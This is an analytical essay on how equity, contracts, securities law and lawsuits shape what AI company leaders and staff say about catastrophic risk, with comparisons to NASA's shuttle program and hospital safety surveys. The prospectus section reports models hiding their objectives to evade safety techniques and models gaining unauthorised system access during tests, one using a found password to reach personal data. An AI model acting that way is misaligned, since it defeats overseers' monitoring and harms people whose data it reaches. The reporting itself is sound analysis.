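Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity to discourage criticism far more directly. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that departing employees who refused to sign the company's secret non-disparagement agreement, or who later broke it, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. People who leave a job normally lose only their unvested shares.

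Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI when he left in April 2024. He believed that refusing would cost him his equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth and *The New York Times* valued at roughly $1.7 million. He later kept the shares, but he did not know that he would when he refused, so his decision is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company. It is weaker evidence about typical employees, since few people would risk most of their savings for that right.

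Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Altman had signed one of them in April 2023, which made his claim not to have known harder to accept, though he may have signed without reading every clause. Piper also found that the company had given some people only seven days to sign and warned them that refusing could affect their equity.

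On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most people who had accepted one, but not those whom the company had also promised not to criticise.

OpenAI still controlled who could sell shares and how many. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million in a share sale but limited former employees to $2 million. After complaints, OpenAI said it would treat both groups alike. According to Goldman, former employees could sell up to $10 million that December.

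In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about other OpenAI agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates share sales. They said the company had required employees to give up their right to a federal reward for reporting wrongdoing and to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

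OpenAI's exit terms are the best evidence in this section of money restricting speech, because the contract itself set a financial penalty for criticizing the company. The terms restricted only criticism of OpenAI, so a former employee could say that superintelligence might kill everyone without breaking the agreement, but could not safely add that OpenAI was careless. That may help explain why some people who left changed what they said about their employer more than what they said about the technology.

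Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, had stopped including them by default, and would let people who had signed them disclose that they had. Anthropic's terms were therefore milder than OpenAI's, though they could still have kept some criticism private.

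### The right to warn and its limits

On June 4, 2024, soon after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew a lot about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. They also complained, as supporters of SB 1047 did, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct.

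The signatories asked companies to make four promises:

- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let current and former employees raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

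The fourth promise, the most ambitious, was to protect employees who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone steal a model. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would decide too quickly that the other channels had failed.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. The group is small, but this pattern is what we would expect if current employees feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who signed by name. He said he had no particular warning to give about his present or former employers but thought people should be free to give one.

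California turned a narrower version of these demands into law with SB 53. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

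The law gives these employees no special right to talk to the public. A safety researcher who told the attorney general about a dangerous test result would have much stronger protection than one who posted it on X. This part of the law probably would not have protected Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, even if he had reported to the state, because managing safety risks was not his job. Other California laws may still protect him if he reported something illegal.

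SB 53 could give the government more information without making employees more outspoken in public. Reports to the attorney general are largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often employees use the law or whether it has made them less afraid.

### What executives owe to investors and the public

Executives need investors to keep paying for computers. Rijo reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate the company would take about 13 years to bring in as much as it had promised to spend. Anthropic therefore has to grow very quickly, and its executives have to persuade investors that it will.

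Investors want to hear that the technology will be extremely powerful and that the company can control it. Warnings about catastrophe fit the first claim but not the second. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is AI that helps build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In his essays, Amodei describes the same process as a serious danger and argues that governments should slow it down. The two accounts are compatible if he wants everyone to slow down together, but each emphasizes what suits its audience.

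OpenAI's delayed IPO shows how hard it is to separate safety concerns from business ones. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A few days earlier, Nolan had reported that the company's timetable was slipping towards 2027. OpenAI later cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Altman may have been sincere about safety and also glad of a reason to wait.

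In February 2026 Altman had no equity in OpenAI and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fore, while Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion. If only share ownership mattered, Altman should have been much freer to warn than Brockman, but a chief executive without shares still cares about power, reputation and keeping the company alive. Altman's calm tone in 2025 can't be explained by the value of his own OpenAI shares, but it could still have reflected the company's interests.

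Anthropic's founders kept almost all of their shares when the company went public. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling about 23.6 million shares at $83, for a total of $1.96 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the seven founders received nearly $2 billion, which matches that total. Each founder would therefore have sold only about 1.4% of their shares. Someone who secretly expected the company to fail would probably have sold more, though founders rarely sell much in a first offering because it alarms other investors. After giving away the 80% of their equity they have pledged, each would still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

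Executives have no legal duty to protect the share price by staying quiet about danger. Directors of an ordinary company have wide freedom to decide what is good for it in the long run, which usually includes avoiding a disaster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors even more room to put safety ahead of profit. Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 on the condition that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

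Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public interest, as long as they own at least $2 million of stock or 2% of the company. Many Anthropic employees could soon meet that threshold with their own shares, though options they haven't exercised would not count. In theory, engineers who thought the board was ignoring a catastrophic risk could sue. They would be unlikely to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, even if others dislike it.

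Customers put pressure on executives too. In the weeks before Anthropic's public filing, the company released new models whose safety filters interrupted less often, because customers had complained that the old ones refused too many legitimate requests. Meanwhile, OpenAI, which was further from a listing, was stressing the dangers of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* predicted that both companies would swing between optimism and caution as they tried to please investors and regulators. The contrast between the two companies fits the idea that a company becomes more commercial as its listing approaches, but it is only one comparison, and Anthropic may have just built better filters.

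### Political spending

A company's lobbyists make its case to legislators, often more bluntly than its executives do in public. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Those figures exclude its lobbying on SB 1047 in California and the AI Act in Europe. Anthropic more than doubled its federal lobbying spending in 2024, to about $720,000.

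Election spending is far larger. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation, according to Wired. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. The four OpenAI employees known to have backed the side opposing Brockman's gave $215,000 in total, nearly all of it from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe.

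The Brockmans therefore gave more than 100 times as much as the four employees together. But the Brockmans' $25 million is less than 0.1% of a $30 billion stake, while Cerón Uribe's $200,000 is about 13% of an average OpenAI employee's stock award for one year. The employees' donations are too small to have much political effect, but Cerón Uribe's is much better evidence of strong personal conviction than its share of the total suggests.

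These records are incomplete. Campaign groups must name their larger donors, and usually those donors' employers, but some nonprofits that spend money on politics do not have to. Employees may have given to those nonprofits without appearing in public records.

Political money helps explain why executives' policy positions get more attention in Washington than those of their staff. It doesn't show whether donating changed anyone's public statements about risk.

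### Why a prospectus has to mention catastrophe

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and finances. SEC rules require the prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For something that may never happen, courts judge materiality by considering both how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

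Under this test, even a small chance of catastrophe can be material. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a 1% chance of an event that destroyed the company would be an expected loss of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its revenue in the third quarter. Investors would want to know about that for financial reasons alone.

Investors who lose money can sue over a false or misleading registration statement, including one that leaves out a material risk. The company may be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully. Adding a warning costs very little, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

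*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI developed without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it "operate with a high degree of autonomy". The company also warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new models and make them safe.

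Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. It also warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator privileges and reach someone's personal information.

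In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo found no such wording in the filing from a week earlier. The new disclosure is more useful than the general warning about humanity because it concerns the company's own models and the near future. An executive might prefer to keep such a fact vague, so the company may have disclosed it because of the law. But Anthropic had already talked publicly about AI speeding up its research, and it did not explain why it added the sentence.

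According to Mills, the risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, while SpaceX's filing had 38 out of more than 250. Many of those pages deal with computing contracts, regulation and other ordinary business problems, so length is a poor measure of candour. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentioned extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter.

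A risk factor also doesn't have to include a probability, so Anthropic could print the same sentence whether its executives put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 25%. Securities law therefore pushes executives to admit a danger but gives them little reason to say how likely they think it is.

If executives did give a numerical estimate of the risk, the law would treat it as an opinion. Under Omnicare, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker can be liable for not believing it, if someone can prove what they believed, or for leaving out facts whose absence makes it misleading. An executive can avoid the problem by giving no estimate.

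A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, which gives a company a reason to stress the benefits of its technology. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders described building AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and presented the company as a way to gain the benefits while avoiding the dangers. Ortutay notes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A warning about risk can therefore help meet legal disclosure duties and also attract investors.

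The State of AI, a website, argued before the filing that existential risk had been unusually easy for Anthropic to discuss, because it set the company apart from its rivals, and that a signed legal document would be a more serious test. Anthropic repeated the warning in its filing, and investors didn't seem to mind. Two days before trading began, the company expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold them at $83, and they closed their first day at $97.17. Investors may have thought catastrophe unlikely, or reasoned that the value of their shares would hardly matter if it happened.

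The employees who spoke out in September may also have influenced the filing, though nobody has published the drafts that would confirm this. Nolan reported that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had said so publicly seven weeks earlier, and leaving it out would have prompted questions from investors who had read their posts. If the employees did influence the filing, their candor can make it legally safer for executives to be candid as well.

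Securities law can also keep companies quiet. Before a public filing, a company must not say anything that could increase demand for its shares. When Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before their 2004 share sale, the company had to add the text to its prospectus. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing in a few sentences. The announcement cited the rule that limits such notices and included nothing about the business or its dangers.

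Executives kept warning about AI despite these restrictions. Anthropic called for a way to pause development three days after that notice, and Amodei published his essay on pacing in September, well before the shares went on sale. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies were issuing warnings and releasing stronger models while they prepared to go public. It suggested that the companies might sincerely want rules that bind everyone, or might be protecting their reputations with papers that require them to give up nothing.

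OpenAI filed its own draft confidentially on June 8 and then put off its listing, so its risk factors are not yet public. OpenAI has less of a reputation for gloom to maintain, so if they use similar language, legal requirements probably explain much of it.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change its models.

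The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. An executive who publicly calls a product safe while internal reports describe serious problems takes a legal risk, so the investigation should discourage false reassurance. But the commission can also subpoena internal documents, which could make private records less honest. An engineer who knows that a government lawyer may read a message might choose milder words or call instead.

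On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits asked the court to use California's laws on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs relied partly on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so executives who warn the public can now expect their warnings to be quoted in complaints against their companies.

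The suit gives executives a new reason to say less. Engineers' statements could also end up in court, but the companies are the defendants, and their leaders' words carry more weight. Amodei still published his second essay on pacing 18 days after the suit and repeated his call for limits. But the suit may have led lawyers to soften other statements before they became public.

### Where the pressures fall

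In the table below, "not documented" means that the incentive is real but there is no good evidence that it has changed what people say about risk.

| Pressure | Who feels it | Likely direction | Evidence of an effect on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that have not vested | Staff, especially recent recruits | Towards silence | Not documented; one unreliable survey reports the fear |
| Shares already sold | Long-serving staff | Towards freedom to speak or leave | Not documented |
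| OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024 | Departing staff | Towards silence about the company | Strong for criticism of OpenAI; weak for estimates of AI risk |
| Fear of retaliation | Current staff | Towards silence or anonymity | Modest; all four current OpenAI staff who signed *A Right to Warn* withheld their names |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Safety staff | Towards reporting to officials, not the public | Not documented |
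| The share sale pending in November 2023 | OpenAI staff | Towards supporting Altman | Plausible but mixed with other motives; says little about risk |
| Fundraising and computing bills | Executives | Towards claims of both power and control | Not documented; Altman and Amodei warned while raising money |
| Lobbying and political donations | Executives, and a few staff | Towards the donor's preferred laws | Clear for policy positions; not documented for statements about risk |
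| Liability for a prospectus | Executives and directors | Towards admitting risks without estimating them | Good; Anthropic disclosed catastrophic risk and specific incidents |
| Limits on publicity before a share sale | Executives | Towards silence | Visible in Anthropic's short notice; did not stop its warnings |
| Federal subpoenas | Both groups | Against false reassurance in public and candour in writing | Not documented |
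| The November 2026 suit | Mainly executives | Towards fewer public warnings | Not documented; Amodei published another warning afterwards |

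## Managers and engineers asked about the same risk in other industries

Nobody has asked an AI company's executives and engineers the same question about catastrophe and published the answers by rank. Investigators and researchers have done something close to that at NASA and in hospitals. There, both groups judged the same hazard inside the same organisation, so their differences are more likely to be due to rank.

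### The chance of losing a shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

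The estimate of 1 in 100 came from counting earlier rocket failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle needed explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 fairer for a mature rocket. Feynman thought very careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that Ullian settled on about 1 in 100 for the shuttle.

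NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. In a February 1985 safety analysis, they wrote that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it had a crew, and that they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA did take more care with a crewed vehicle, but that care would have had to prevent 1,999 of every 2,000 failures to reduce the risk from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000.

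NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. That is about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two accidents are too few to measure the risk precisely. They are consistent with anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, but the managers' figure is far outside that range.

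NASA later concluded that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight, according to a *Florida Today* story reposted on collectSPACE. John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but Ullian came fairly close just by counting earlier failures.

### Five estimates for the same engines

Feynman wanted to know whether managers and engineers also disagreed about parts of the shuttle that had not failed. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the engines and boosters, he asked three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. Feynman recalled that the engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that the chance could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, minus a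 tiny amount he put at 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds equaled 500 missions by one engine, which gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he thought the risk to a mission from unknown problems alone was at least 1 in 500. The table shows the estimates in his appendix.

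| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The two groups of engineers disagreed with each other more than Rocketdyne's engineers disagreed with NASA's managers. Rocketdyne's engineers may have known the engines better, or counted fewer problems as failures. They may also have had too much faith in their own company's product. AI engineers are also judging a product their employer sells.

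Differences in who chose to speak cannot explain the disagreement at Marshall, because everyone Feynman asked gave an answer. The engineers gave their figures with a manager in the room, so they do not seem to have been hiding their views. The accident may have made them more pessimistic, but Lovingood had seen it too.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, in which case pressure shaped what they said. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, in which case the two groups had different information.

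His account of how NASA approved flights also suggests motivated belief. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, and on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded a third of one ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". But the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and calling the bridge safe because it was still standing. He thought officials had fooled themselves, partly because the launch schedule left too little time to meet the original standards.

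Managers and engineers did not disagree like this everywhere at NASA. Those who worked on the shuttle's flight software communicated well and kept their standards high, even though they depended on the same funding as the rest of the agency. A separate team tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. But some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

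### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

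That evening Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA in a teleconference that the company advised against launching below 53°F. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs what happened next from the participants' testimony. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights.

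The engineers' evidence had a weakness, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

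Lund's reversal is unusually good evidence about the effect of a person's role, because he changed his recommendation within an hour or so while looking at much the same data. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. He had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but it may be true. Someone who thinks an accident is fairly likely will oppose a launch if the rule is to fly only with proof of safety, but may accept it if the rule is to fly unless there is proof of danger. Nobody on the call gave a probability, so we don't know whether Lund's estimate of the risk changed at all.

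The most senior officials knew much less. The launch director, the head of the shuttle programme and two others told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Marshall's director had heard only that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. Yet Feynman learned about scorched O-rings from engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory before the commission had met, so senior officials could have found out about the problem by asking the right engineers.

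### Hospital managers and front-line staff

Hospital surveys are much more representative than the shuttle case, which involves only a few people and became famous because of a disaster. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) surveyed a random sample of staff at 92 hospitals in 2004 and 2005 and received 18,361 responses. It measured how often people gave a "problematic" answer, one that suggested a poor safety climate, such as saying that they feared punishment for a mistake.

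*Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ, reports that 12.4% of senior managers' answers were problematic, compared with 17.6% of front-line workers'. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the gap at 4.8 percentage points. Supervisors were in between, 3.1 points above senior managers. The gap is consistent but modest, and most answers from both groups were favourable.

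The gap depended heavily on profession.

| Group | Senior managers' problematic answers | Front-line workers' problematic answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 12.4% | 17.6% | 5.2 points |
| Nurses | 11.5% | 19.1% | 7.6 points |
| Physicians | 16.1% | 17.0% | 0.9 points |

The researchers suggested that physicians in senior management agree with their front-line colleagues because most of them still treat patients, while nurses usually stop after promotion. This would support the explanation based on information, that managers become more optimistic because they lose contact with the work, not simply because they have a senior job to protect. But physicians may also find it easier to speak freely, because they can return to full-time medicine if they lose a management post.

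But the same survey found that senior managers were about as likely as front-line workers to have encountered unsafe care at least once, so they were not simply unaware of it. Front-line workers may have seen it far more often, though. They also cited fear of blame or punishment more often (33.8%, compared with 18.8% of senior managers). Staff who are afraid report fewer problems, so their managers can become sincerely overconfident.

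AHRQ adds that the hospitals with the widest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. Poor communication might cause both, but the pattern could also be partly arithmetic, since low ratings from front-line workers would lower a hospital's overall score and widen the gap.

Studies elsewhere also mostly found that managers view safety more favorably than frontline staff do. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, managers gave the fewest problematic answers (7.45%) and physicians the most (10.19%). *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture* found that managers rated hospital management's support for safety at 3.91 out of 5, while practical nurses rated it at 3.21. However, only 23 managers took part, and they were partly rating themselves. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* found managers slightly more positive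 overall, but more negative than physicians or nurses about psychological safety, which is roughly whether people feel able to speak up.

### NASA's staff after the second accident

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. A year later the consulting firm BST surveyed the agency's staff anonymously and published the results in *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004). About 45% of NASA's federal employees responded. Executive leaders rated how much the organisation valued safety at an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.16 among other senior leaders, 3.98 among ordinary managers, and 3.89 among staff without management duties.

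Even when they answered anonymously, executives were more positive than the people below them, as we would expect if they were sincere. But when BST compared all managers with all other staff, it found very similar views, which it called unusual. There were too few executives to affect the managers' average much. Managers were also more sceptical than other staff about whether employees reported incidents.

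The 2.6% of survey respondents who would not say which part of NASA they worked in had scores about a quarter of a point lower on average. BST thought that many of them feared the consequences of being identified, and that others with the same fear might not have responded at all.

### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

In these cases, senior managers usually saw less danger, or fewer safety problems, than the people doing the work. Pressure from a customer probably affected Thiokol's decision, but the hospital studies and the NASA survey suggest that many managers sincerely held a more favorable view than their staff did.

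If AI companies followed this pattern, their executives would give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than their engineers. Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg fit it fairly well, since they talk less about losing control of AI than many researchers do. Dario Amodei doesn't fit it, because he has put the risk as high as 25%, while at least one of his employees, Jeremy Hadfield, did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet. Samuel Marks's impression that senior employees are more concerned also contradicts the pattern.

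One reason may be funding. NASA needed the government to believe that the shuttle was reliable, so a high estimate of the risk was bad for its budget. AI companies need investors to believe that their technology will be extremely powerful, and a warning about catastrophe can help persuade them. Another possible reason is that some AI executives are still close to the research, as physicians who manage hospitals are close to patients.

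The lack of a track record for AI catastrophes is a bigger problem for the comparison. The shuttle engineers deserved more trust because they had evidence that their managers dismissed, such as Ullian's count of 121 failed rockets. An engineer who puts the risk from AI at 50% and an executive who puts it at 5% are both relying on judgement, as NASA's managers did. The shuttle case therefore gives us no reason to assume that the engineer is right.

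Waiting would not help much to show whose estimate is right either. NASA's estimates could eventually be checked against 135 shuttle flights, but a permanent loss of human control could happen only once. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 5% and another at 20%. They give a safe outcome probabilities of 95% and 80%, so reaching 2040 safely would favour the first estimate by a factor of only about 1.2.

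AI companies do have a record of smaller failures, which they could use to compare executives with engineers. A company could ask both groups to predict how many times its agents will gain unauthorised access to a computer in the next six months, or how often a model will deceive the system monitoring it, and then count the incidents. If the executives' predictions were consistently too low, the executives would probably be missing something the engineers knew. This would test the complaint by some AI employees that their leaders are out of touch, though it would not show whose estimate of extinction risk was better.

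Feynman's account of slipping standards may apply more directly. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, and a company under pressure from competitors can find good arguments for each change. But OpenAI paused some of its work after the July incident, even though no catastrophe had followed, whereas NASA had kept launching shuttles after finding eroded O-rings.

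Many AI engineers also own millions of dollars' worth of equity in their companies, whereas NASA's engineers had no such stake in the shuttle. AI engineers may be more like the engineers at Rocketdyne, whose estimate was much closer to management's, than those at Marshall. If AI executives and engineers gave the same low estimate, that would be less reassuring than agreement between NASA's managers and Marshall's engineers would have been.
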